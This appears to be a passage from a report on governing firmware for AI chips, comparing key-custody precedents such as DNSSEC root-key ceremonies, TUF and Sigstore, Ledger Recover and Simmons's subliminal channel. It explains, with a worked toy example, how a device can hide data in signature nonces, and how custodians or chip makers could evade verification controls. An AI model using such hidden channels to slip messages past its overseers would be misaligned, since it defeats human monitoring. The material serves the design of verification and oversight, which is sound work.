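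China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. China's counter-terrorism law requires telecommunications and internet companies to give the security services technical help, including with decryption. Neither provision mentions a court's approval. Both refer to assistance "in accordance with law". Lawyers disagree about how much that phrase limits the provisions, but a foreign buyer of Chinese chips would have no practical way to test the limit.

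The secrecy of a government order matters as much as its power to compel. If the order Apple received in 2016 had been secret, the company could not have made its case to its customers. A custodian of AI chip firmware under a secret order might submit the firmware it was ordered to sign to the other approvers as a routine repair.

### Ledger's wallet update

Ledger, a French company, makes devices that store the secret keys to people's cryptocurrency. Customers buy them because the keys are supposed to stay inside a secure chip. In November 2022 the company wrote on Twitter that a firmware update could not extract those keys.

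Six months later Ledger announced a paid backup service called Recover, first for its Nano X model. New firmware would encrypt the secret used to generate a wallet's keys, split it into three parts and send the parts to three companies, any two of which could restore it. The customer had to subscribe and approve the export on the device. Many customers objected that the firmware could export the secret. Ledger's support staff then acknowledged that it had always been possible to write such firmware, and that customers had always trusted the company not to do so.

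Ledger, which held the signing power, changed its mind about what its product should do. No thief or government was involved, so there was no compromised key to revoke. Ledger had sold about six million devices of all models by then. It postponed its Recover service, promised to publish more of its code, and launched the service in October 2023. Customers who did not subscribe could avoid the function only by staying on old firmware and going without later fixes.

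The Ledger case is the closest precedent for version 8. The hardware stayed the same, the signature was valid, and the new firmware could export information that buyers believed the device would never release. An important difference is that Ledger announced the change and asked for each customer's consent. Ledger split the wallet secret among three companies, but it still decided alone whether to release the firmware.

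### Remote access to Norwegian buses

The Norwegian tests concerned a power that nobody is known to have misused. In 2025 Ruter, the Oslo area's public transport authority, drove two electric buses into a mine, where the rock blocked outside signals, and examined their electronics. One was a new bus from Yutong, a Chinese manufacturer, and the other an older model from the Dutch company VDL.

Yutong had remote access to its bus, including the battery and power supply control system, for diagnostics and software updates. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive updates over the air. The Yutong bus's cameras were not connected to the internet, and Ruter reported no sign that Yutong had interfered with a vehicle.

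Ruter did not control the update key, but it could cut off the manufacturer's remote access by removing a bus's SIM card. Doing so would also block repairs made over that connection. Ruter instead planned stricter requirements for future purchases and a way to delay incoming updates so that its staff could inspect them first. In Denmark, the transport agency Movia, which ran 262 Yutong buses, began looking into the same risk.

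An AI data centre could adopt Ruter's delay for ordinary firmware, although a chip that needed a new licence every three days would leave little time for inspection. The tests are also relevant to mechanisms that can disable a chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends that several parties approve any enforcement action, which is meant to prevent the kind of control a bus maker has when it can stop a city's fleet by itself.

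### Flaws in permanent boot code

One could read all these cases as arguments for chips that accept no updates. The main evidence against such chips is the record of code that cannot be changed.

In 2018 security researchers disclosed a flaw in the read-only start-up code of the Nintendo Switch, a game console built around an Nvidia chip. The flaw let owners run software that Nintendo had not approved. Nintendo had sold almost 18 million consoles by then, and Nvidia could correct the code only in units that had not left the factory.

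Apple had the same problem in 2019, when a researcher published a flaw in the start-up code of six years of iPhones, from the 4S to the X. No update could remove the flaw from those phones, though newer models did not have it. An attacker had to connect a cable to the phone, and the attack did not survive a restart or reveal the passcode, so most iPhone users had little to fear.

A governed AI chip would be more exposed to a flaw of that kind, because its owner may want to defeat its controls and has the physical access to repeat the attack after every restart. The Switch is therefore the better comparison.

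### What AI agents found in root-of-trust firmware

Designers usually argue that a root of trust is small enough to get right before manufacture. MacDonald and colleagues tested a similar claim with Mjolnir, a system of AI agents that searched Caliptra and two similar projects for flaws. One agent reads each source file and proposes flaws. A second, instructed to be sceptical, tries to reject them, and a third writes a test that triggers each remaining flaw in the unmodified code.

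Of the 64 findings that maintainers confirmed, 37 were in Caliptra's runtime firmware. These came from nine scans with three AI models, and the researchers did not remove repeats between scans, so the number of distinct flaws is lower. The other 27 came from single scans of other code: nine in the firmware of Caliptra's added control unit, ten in a project called OpenPRoT, three in OpenTitan's firmware, and five in OpenTitan's hardware design, where a flaw that reaches production persists in every chip.

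The researchers counted missing safeguards as well as direct breaches, so many of the findings are not ready-made attacks. The maintainers did not always agree on what qualified. On 56 findings from Caliptra's runtime firmware that more than one person labelled, including some from simpler systems, they agreed only about half the time. The researchers settled the disputes by rechecking the source code.

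A second part of the study gives a better idea of how often firmware needs repair. The researchers reviewed the changes Caliptra's developers made to its core firmware after a March 2026 release and found 34 fixes for security defects between April and 27 October, or about one every six days. Most were minor, but five were serious enough for a public security advisory, or one every six weeks. A chip updated every three months would often have been running with a published flaw.

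The agents were tested on the same 34 defects. Given the March version, Mjolnir found 10 with one Google model and 17 with a stronger one. The best of the simpler systems, a single agent with a short prompt, found 7 and 12 respectively. Repeated scans also gave different results. In five runs on the runtime firmware, 16 of the 25 distinct issues appeared in only one run.

This weakens the case for permanent code but does not defeat it. Designers can now scan a boot program many times before manufacture, for $8 to $180 a run, and three projects already use Mjolnir to check proposed changes. But Mjolnir's best result still missed half the known defects. Attackers can run the same searches on published code, with better models each year, while the code in the chip stays the same. Designers should therefore make very little code permanent, and the rest needs a custodian who can sign repairs quickly.

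### What the public record leaves out

These incidents are a biased sample. The Nvidia and MSI thefts became public because criminals wanted money or attention and published what they took. Researchers found the PKfail keys because the firmware was available for download. An intelligence agency that copied a signing key would try to leave no trace, and a company under a British notice is not allowed to discuss it.

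The record is incomplete even for known attacks. The Cyber Safety Review Board complained of chronic underreporting by companies, and some organisations that Lapsus$ was known to have hit declined to take part in the board's review. Searches can also miss misuse. Binarly examined the firmware on MSI's website after the theft and found no malicious additions, but this check would not reveal a forged file sent to one target.

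The sample is therefore useful evidence about careless storage but offers very little about covert misuse. It can't be used to estimate a yearly rate of compromise to replace the invented 5% in the earlier calculation. The lack of a proven backdoor in Nvidia's chips doesn't settle that dispute either. The product counts, however, overstate misuse if read as a measure of it, because they measure exposure and most of the exposed computers were probably never attacked.

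### Which failures joint custody would have stopped

Joint custody works best against theft. If MSI's firmware had needed signatures from three of five separate companies, the break-in at MSI would have given the thieves only one of the three keys they needed. The same applies to Nvidia's certificates. A second approver might also have caught the driver that accidentally removed Nvidia's mining limit, if they had tested it.

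That protection depends on separate keys and separate suppliers. Both can easily be missing, as in PKfail, where competing manufacturers had copied one sample key from the same supplier's kit.

| Case | Exposure | Could anyone revoke the key? | Repair | Would 3-of-5 approval have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia certificates, 2022 | No count of PCs | Yes | Followed the first misuse | Yes, with keys at separate organisations |
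| MSI keys, 2023 | 57 products for firmware keys, 116 or 166 for Boot Guard | Not the Boot Guard keys | Replace the computers | Yes, with keys at separate organisations |
| PKfail, 2024 | At least 813 products | Yes, by updating each machine | Months for supported models, longer for others | No, the makers had never installed proper keys |
| Order to Apple, 2016 | One phone | Not applicable | Order cancelled after six weeks | Only if enough approvers could refuse |
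| Ledger Recover, 2023 | About six million devices sold | Not applicable | Launch delayed, function kept | Only if approvers represented customers |
| Yutong buses, 2025 | Two buses tested | Operator can cut the connection | Inspection of updates planned | Yes, if the approvers were independent of Yutong |
| Switch and iPhone boot flaws, 2018 and 2019 | Almost 18 million consoles, six years of iPhones | Not applicable | New hardware only | No, the flaws bypassed the signature check |

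In the Apple and Ledger cases, who approves the firmware matters more than how many signatures it needs. Five American companies could all have received the same order as Apple, and five of Ledger's business partners might have welcomed a new subscription service. In both cases, an approver who answered to the device's owner would have had a reason to object.

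## The record of signing power held jointly

The internet's naming system has the longest public record of a signing key that no single person can use. Its operator has held numbered signing sessions since 2010, reaching the 63rd in November 2026, and publishes their scripts and videos. Volunteers who want the system to work share control of the key. Software projects have also divided signing power among people who cooperate willingly. Arms control is a better test of whether joint control works among parties who distrust each other, but rival states there have mostly tried to share the checking of signatures that a machine produces.

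### Who controls the internet's root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Its original design lacked strong protection against forged answers, so engineers later added signatures in an extension called DNSSEC. The signatures form a hierarchy with the root zone at the top. A resolver, the server that looks up names for users, stores the root's public key and starts from it to check the signatures below, much as a chip starts from the public key in its fuses.

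Governments and companies argued about who should hold the private key before anyone created it. In October 2008 the US Commerce Department's NTIA asked for comments on six possible arrangements in *Enhancing the Security and Stability of the Internet's Domain Name*. Under one, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, two or more organisations would each have held a share of the key.

VeriSign, the American company that compiles and distributes the root zone, had suggested joint holders a month earlier in its *Root Zone Signing Proposal* (2008). It named the twelve organisations that run the root servers, arguing that a single holder could fail or be captured by others who wanted control of the root. Only three of the twelve were based outside the United States, and those three could have blocked a signature only if at least ten of the twelve had to agree. VeriSign also offered to store the equipment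 itself, as a contractor.

In the end one organisation, ICANN, got the job of running the root key. ICANN is a Californian non-profit that coordinates the internet's names and numbers, and it runs the key through an affiliate called PTI. It invites outsiders to take part as individuals. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, a list kept by the ICANN team that manages the root, names 14 officers, seven for each of two sites. They come from 13 countries, including Zimbabwe, Chile, Sri Lanka and Iceland, and only one is listed as American. A Russian served from 2010 to 2023. The officers may not be directly affiliated with ICANN, PTI or Verisign, and none represents a government.

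The signing key is in hardware security modules, which ICANN keeps in safes at El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. The officers do not hold shares of it. Each has a metal key to a safe deposit box at one site, and the box contains a smart card. A module will sign only after three of that site's seven cards have been inserted. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), which is public, sets the PIN for every card to 11223344, so the protection comes entirely from the safes, the boxes and the people watching.

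This is a weaker form of sharing than the threshold signatures described earlier, because each module holds the whole key and anyone who could break into one could sign without the officers. Signing produces one ordinary RSA signature, which doesn't reveal who was present.

Seven more volunteers hold shares of a second key, which encrypts the backups of the root key in case of disaster. Any five of them can restore this second key. They take their shares home, and once a year each has to prove that they still have theirs. The encrypted backups stay at the two sites, so the seven could not sign anything even if they conspired. One of them is from China and has served since 2010.

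ICANN still controls both buildings, which are in the United States, and it has already had the boxes of two resigning officers drilled open. If an American court ordered ICANN to sign something, the officers could refuse to attend, but they could not physically prevent it. Davies (2020), who runs the ICANN team, acknowledges this in *Root KSK Management in 2020* and explains that the design is mainly meant to prevent undetected access, because ICANN can replace a key once it knows that someone has accessed it. That aim is reasonable for a naming system, but with AI chips, replacing the key would not bring back reports that the chips had already sent.

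### A signing ceremony

ICANN calls each session a ceremony and usually holds four a year. CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), by a Verisign engineer, explains that Verisign alone holds a second key, the zone-signing key, which it uses to sign the root zone's contents and replaces every three months. The root key signs only the list of current keys, so that resolvers can verify that Verisign's latest key is genuine.

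A typical ceremony goes as follows:

1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends ICANN a file with the public keys for the coming quarter.
2. At the site, staff and officers take a module, a laptop and the smart cards out of the safes, following a printed script. The laptop starts from a DVD that nobody can overwrite.
3. Officers insert their cards, and the module becomes active.
4. The laptop reads Verisign's file and shows its SHA-256 hash as 32 ordinary words, one for each byte.
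5. A Verisign employee, whose identity the others have checked, reads out the words from Verisign's own copy. Everyone compares them with the screen.
6. If the words match, the administrator tells the program to sign. ICANN sends the signatures back to Verisign, usually the next day.

Most ceremonies take three to four hours, according to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*. ICANN streams them live, and anyone who attends can object. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) provides the annotated script, footage from three cameras, the laptop's operating system and the logs from the latest ceremony, held on 12 November. With these, an outsider can reconstruct nearly everything that happened to the key during the ceremony.

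The officers check only that the file is the one Verisign sent, which the 32 words prove, and that nobody used the module for anything else, which the script proves. The ceremony does not check whether Verisign will use its own key honestly. The policy reduces the risk by allowing the root key to sign only the list of keys, or itself as proof of possession.

If the five custodians in the hypothetical case copied this procedure, they would approve version 8. The chip maker's employee would read out 32 words, the words would match, and the video would show no errors. The result would be even worse if the custodians copied DNSSEC's division of labour, in which the shared key only approves a working key that one company then uses alone. The chip maker could then sign any firmware it liked for three months at a time without the custodians seeing any of it.

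### The safe that would not open

DNSSEC signatures expire, as FlexHEG firmware would. Each signature on the list of keys lasts at most 21 days, and a ceremony normally produces nine overlapping sets to cover a quarter. If the ceremonies stopped, the last set would run out and resolvers that check signatures would reject the root's answers. ICANN therefore has a hard deadline every three months, and twice in 2020 it came under pressure to meet that deadline.

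On 11 February 2020, the day before a key signing ceremony in El Segundo, staff tried to replace the lock on a safe. The lock accepted the combination, but the bolt did not move. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) announced the ceremony's delay the next day and stressed that the safe's contents were not at risk.

A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days. The drilling set off the lock's anti-burglary mechanisms, and nobody could see what was broken inside. Davies also worried that the officers would have to fly home before the safe was open, which would have left ICANN with a working key and no quorum. They stayed, and the ceremony took place on 16 February, four days late. In the previous ten years, ICANN had solved every problem on the day it arose.

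The delay did no damage because ICANN works well ahead. The signatures were for April to June, so 45 days remained before anyone needed them. If a group of custodians signed each firmware renewal in the last week before expiry, the same delay would cause chips to start locking down before the locksmith finished drilling.

### Signing without the officers

The next ceremony was due in Culpeper on 23 April 2020, when the pandemic had stopped most air travel. ICANN had spread its officers around the world to make conspiracy difficult, and it couldn't bring three of them together. Davies described that dispersal as "basically your worst enemy" in recovering from a threat like the pandemic.

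The earlier calculation treated custodians' absences as independent, and a pandemic breaks that assumption.

ICANN normally calls more than three officers to each ceremony in case a flight is delayed, but the extra officers were no help when nobody could fly.

ICANN's staff considered drilling open the deposit boxes, moving the date and, as a last resort, leaving the root zone unsigned. When Davies put the options to a public mailing list in March, Myasoedov (2020) objected that using the officers' credentials in their absence would "shatter confidence" in the whole model.

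During the COVID-19 pandemic, ICANN held a key signing ceremony with the officers' consent but without them in the room. Four of the seven officers each sent their credentials to a different staff member in the Los Angeles area. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that the ceremony moved to El Segundo, where only seven people were present, all of whom worked for ICANN or PTI. The officers took part by video and could interrupt. To avoid another meeting that year, the group signed nine months of material instead of three, and ICANN released it to Verisign a quarter at a time.

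ICANN had to change its rules before the ceremony, and the policy's change log shows that on 7 April, 16 days beforehand, it added a provision for signing further ahead. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) records the board's approval of the plan on 16 April. Davies acknowledged that the sites had always been able to operate without a quorum of officers in a disaster, but that nobody had properly defined what counted as a disaster.

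ICANN's employees held four credentials at the ceremony, when three were enough to sign. The public could watch live, and nobody has suggested that ICANN misused the key. The community accepted the arrangement because it trusted ICANN. China and the United States would each be unlikely to mail a credential to the staff of a company from the other country. States that share a firmware key would need to agree beforehand who may act for an absent custodian and what event triggers the substitution, since whoever can declare the emergency may be able to sign alone.

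Signing ahead is easier to copy. Custodians could sign three successive extensions of the current firmware and release one each quarter, so a custodian who then refused to cooperate could not stop the chips until nine months had passed. They could not sign ahead a repair for a flaw that nobody has found, and if someone leaked the unreleased extensions, a faulty version would be able to keep running. ICANN's policy requires consent from both ICANN's side and Verisign's to make signatures early, and it requires those signatures to be stored safely.

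### Replacing the root key

*The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) describes how long it takes to replace a public key that millions of machines already trust. ICANN planned the first change for 11 October 2017. In the preceding months, resolvers had begun to report which root keys they trusted, but the reports were confusing. Some resolvers listed keys that the root had never used, and others alternated between reporting that they had the new key and that they lacked it. ICANN postponed the change by a year to investigate and to contact operators who seemed unprepared.

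The change went ahead on 11 October 2018 with few disruptions, and more than two weeks later ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018) concluded that operators had been well prepared. The postponement was cautious, but it was safe only because nobody had stolen the old key.

ICANN then planned to change the key every three years. The pandemic disrupted that schedule, and ICANN had to abandon a new key generated in 2023 because the makers of the security modules were about to stop supporting them. ICANN bought modules from another supplier, generated a replacement key in April 2024, and published its public half in January 2025.

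Most resolvers learn a new root key automatically. The old key signs the new one, and a resolver trusts the new key after seeing it continuously for 30 days. The wait gives ICANN time to notice if someone who stole the old key tries to introduce their own. After about 500 days, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their keys had the new one.

The switch took place on 11 October 2026 at 14:00 UTC. Four days later, ICANN announced that it had gone as planned, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the company that runs Japan's national domain. ICANN was still assessing reports that some systems were affected. It intends to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* schedules that key's deletion and the generation of another key for the end of April.

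Almost two and a half years passed between the creation of the new key and its first use, even though the system's operators are in constant contact with their users. About 3.5% of the reporting resolvers still list the original 2010 key, which ICANN revoked in 2019. Custodians of AI chip firmware would need proof from each chip that it had dropped the old key. Chips in data centres without an internet connection would be the slowest to provide it.

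At the November ceremony for the key change, ICANN signed material for going ahead with the next stage, staying at the current one, or backing out. It can therefore reverse course without calling everyone together again. Firmware custodians could usefully copy this by approving a fallback along with each update, but rollback protection would reject a fallback with a lower version number than the faulty update. To allow a return from version 8 to version 7, the custodians would have to sign version 7's code again as version 9.

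### Separate roles in software repositories

ICANN's policy allows 30 days' notice of an unscheduled ceremony. That is too slow for firmware repairs, because Caliptra's developers disclosed a serious defect about every six weeks. Software repositories, the servers from which computers download programs, have dealt with this by using different keys for slow and fast decisions.

The best-known design is The Update Framework, or TUF. Asokan, Nyman and colleagues (2018), in *ASSURED*, summarise its four roles:

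| Role | What it signs |
|---|---|
| Root | The public keys of all the other roles |
| Targets | The hashes and sizes of software files that users may install |
| Snapshot | The current version of the repository's other signed lists |
| Timestamp | A regular statement of which snapshot is the latest, even if nothing has changed |

Any role can require several signatures. The repository's operators should keep the root keys offline, because everything else depends on them, while a server can hold the timestamp key and sign with it automatically. Each signed list has an expiry date. A thief who stole only the timestamp key could point users at an old snapshot until it expired, but could not approve a new program.

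The targets role can delegate part of its authority, for example over a particular set of files. This would suit the proposal for separate repair and scope keys. A group of states could hold the root keys and delegate authority over most of the firmware to the chip maker, while reserving the reporting program for a role that requires more signatures.

TUF also provides a way to replace root keys. The custodians write a new root file listing the new keys, and it must have enough signatures under both the old list and the new one. Suppose A to E hold the keys under a 3-of-5 rule and E's key is stolen. A, B and C can sign a file that replaces E with F, and their three signatures satisfy both lists. A computer that has been offline for years downloads and checks each root file in turn. There is no 30-day wait, so a repository can drop a stolen key as soon as its users next connect. But the procedure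 also lets A, B and C remove D and E for political reasons, a weakness it shares with a plain 3-of-5 rule.

Sigstore, a free service for signing open-source software, uses TUF to distribute the keys its users need to trust. Five people from different companies and universities have held its root keys, and three signatures are enough to approve a new root file. They can sign from anywhere with small hardware tokens, so a closed border would not have stopped them. Each also has a separate key, and the root file shows who signed. In both respects, Sigstore is a better model for custodians in different countries than a single module in Virginia.

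A TUF root file is easy for its signers to review because it is a short list of keys and rules that a person can read in a few minutes. Firmware with hundreds of thousands of lines is much harder to review, and TUF does not require whoever signs for the targets role to understand the software.

Uptane, a version of TUF for cars, adds a second repository called the director. The car reports what software each component is running, and the director replies with signed instructions for that car alone, tied to its components' serial numbers. Car makers need this because models differ. On AI chips, the same function would let a custodian send a wider report to one customer. A public log could expose this only if it also included the director's instructions.

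Asokan and colleagues criticised both designs for giving no proof that a device had installed an update properly. In their system, the manufacturer authorises the update. A local controller, responsible for the devices on its site, can verify the installation and add conditions, such as a maintenance window. They built the system for cheap connected devices such as sensors, but a data-centre operator could act as the controller for AI chips. The operator could then delay an update long enough to read it, but could not change it.

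### Missile silos and the subliminal channel

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, worked on a harder version of the problem. Sandia develops American nuclear weapons and also designed equipment for verifying arms treaties. Some of that equipment, such as seismic stations to detect underground nuclear tests, would have stood on the other side's territory.

The monitoring state had to be sure that the host had not forged the readings. The host had to be sure that the device sent only the agreed data, because a foreign instrument on its soil could also be used for spying. Signing the readings seemed to satisfy both states. The device would send its data in readable form with a signature, so the host could read every message and check the signature with a public key, but could not produce a false message. Encrypting the readings would have satisfied the monitoring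 state but alarmed the host, which could not have read them.

Simmons found that the signature itself could carry a message. In a 1998 history of the subject, he traced the discovery to 1978, when the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Each report would have needed a signature that the Americans could not forge.

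Many signature methods allow a large number of valid signatures for a single message. A device that can choose between two of them can send one hidden bit, and a device that can choose among 1,024 (2^10) can send ten, which is enough to number 1,000 silos. A sensor could openly transmit "missile present" and hide its silo number in the signature, so Soviet planners would know where to aim. The Americans would see only a truthful message with a valid signature.

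Simmons called this a subliminal channel. His 1983 paper explained it with the example of two prisoners whose warden lets them exchange messages only if he can read them. The prisoners agree because they are allowed to sign their letters, and they plan their escape using messages hidden in the signatures.

The toy signature from the FROST example, (16, 6), shows how the trick works. Its challenge was 5 and the signing key was 7. Suppose a single device produced this signature to send the secret number 4. It used 4 as its nonce, instead of a random number, and published 2^4 = 16. It then computed 4 + 5 × 7 = 39, which is 6 modulo 11. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature is valid. A recipient who also knows the signing key can recover the secret by subtracting 5 × 7 from 6 to get −29, which is 4 modulo 11.

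With a 256-bit key, the hidden number can be about 32 bytes long, the size of one workload fingerprint. The device would encrypt the fingerprint first, because anyone who guessed the nonce could work out the signing key. Each month, 10,000 chips signing one report each could leak 10,000 fingerprints this way, compared with 312 by the trial-and-error method described earlier.

Reading the hidden messages requires knowing each chip's attestation key. In a sound design nobody knows these keys, but a chip maker that had secretly kept copies could read the messages if it also controlled the code that picks the nonce. Foreign buyers therefore have a reason to want the attestation key generated inside the chip rather than loaded at the factory.

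Much smaller leaks would matter too. Some verification schemes would combine reports to show a recipient how many chips were in a region but not which ones. Fourteen hidden bits could identify one chip among 10,000, just as ten could have identified a silo.

### Keeping hidden bits out of signatures

The most direct remedy is a signature method, such as RSA with fixed padding, that allows the device exactly one valid signature for each message. A host can confirm this with the public key alone.

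This remedy relies on RSA, but AI chips need signatures that resist quantum computers, and RSA signatures do not. LMS signatures include a random value that the signer picks, and ML-DSA signers can add randomness as well. Ed25519 is supposed to derive its nonce from the key and the message, but only someone with the private key can tell whether a device has done so, so this requirement gives little assurance to a host who cannot check.

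Another remedy is to have the host supply part of the randomness, as the user's browser does in True2F. The device commits to a number, the host adds one of its own, and the signature has to use the sum. If the device is allowed to abort and retry, it can still leak a few bits by repeating the process until the signature contains them. The host would detect a device that failed 256 times before every report, but perhaps not one that failed once or twice.

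A host can also check for hidden bits afterwards. If the device authenticates its messages with a secret key that it changes every month, the monitor can give the host last month's key once nobody can use it to forge messages. If the authentication method allows only one correct result per message, the host can then recompute everything the device sent and compare. By then the silo numbers would already have reached Moscow, so this check works only where the fear of exposure is enough to deter cheating.

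Simmons also considered how to convince third parties. A monitor that knows the device's secret key could forge evidence of a violation, so a neutral state would have no reason to believe the monitor's accusation. The same problem would arise if the United States accused a Chinese data centre based on reports from a chip whose keys an American company had loaded. For the evidence to be convincing, the accused state would need to have helped set up the device, or at least helped check how its key was made.

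### Signed data from the test ban stations

Rival states use digital signatures every day in the network that monitors the ban on nuclear tests. The treaty's organisation in Vienna has planned 321 stations worldwide to detect explosions underground, in the oceans and in the air, or to sample the air for radioactive particles. The treaty has never taken effect, but most of the stations are running.

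Stations sign their data with private keys held in equipment on site. The organisation acts as a certificate authority, so it vouches for each station's public key and can withdraw its approval. The host country usually provides the people who look after the station. Member states can get the data and check the signatures themselves, and any member that checks would catch a host that altered the readings after signing.

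The members share the ability to verify messages, but no quorum could approve each one because many stations send data around the clock. The arrangement is therefore a precedent for a chip's attestation key, but it offers little precedent for firmware keys. A station's signature does not protect against someone who can replace the software that processes the readings before the station signs them.

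The hosts of these stations also have less to fear than the owners of governed AI chips would. A seismometer measures ground motion, and the host can check its readings against those from its own instruments nearby. The processor in a FlexHEG device would handle the owner's models and customer data, and the owner would have no second device to check what the processor did with them.

### What carries over to AI chips

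| Case | Parties | Hostility between them | How often they sign | Speed in an emergency | What they check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNS root key | 3 of 7 officers, with ICANN's staff | Low | About four times a year | Up to 30 days' notice; four days' delay after the safe failed | Procedure, and that the file is Verisign's |
| Sigstore's root file | 3 of 5 key holders | Low | Occasionally, before the file expires | No travel needed | A short list of keys and rules |
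| Silo sensors, proposed in 1978 | American host and Soviet monitor | High | Every report, by machine | Never used | The host reads every message |
| Test ban stations | Host, organisation and member states | High between some members | Many stations sign continuously | No meeting needed | Members check signatures afterwards |

No case in the table involves highly hostile parties jointly approving complex software. The DNS root key has the signing schedule closest to quarterly firmware updates, and volunteers from a dozen countries have kept to it for 16 years. This does not show that the United States and China could do the same, because the volunteers have no national interest in blocking a list of keys, and ICANN has never had to sign despite a volunteer's objection.

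States would also have to reject ICANN's physical arrangement. If the key is held in one module in one country, the host government can seize it, however many smart cards are needed to use it. Keeping separate keys in separate countries, as Sigstore does, would avoid this, and the chip can check that the firmware has enough signatures. Each state could still follow ICANN's practices at home by publishing the script for the signing session, filming it and inviting the other custodians to watch.

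ICANN's signing ceremony takes an afternoon, but ICANN receives the file weeks earlier, and firmware custodians would need those weeks to read the source code and rebuild the file. They would not have that time for an urgent repair. A TUF-style delegation would let the chip maker release the repair at once, provided that permanent code prevented the repair from changing the reporting program. The custodians could review the repair after the chips had installed it.
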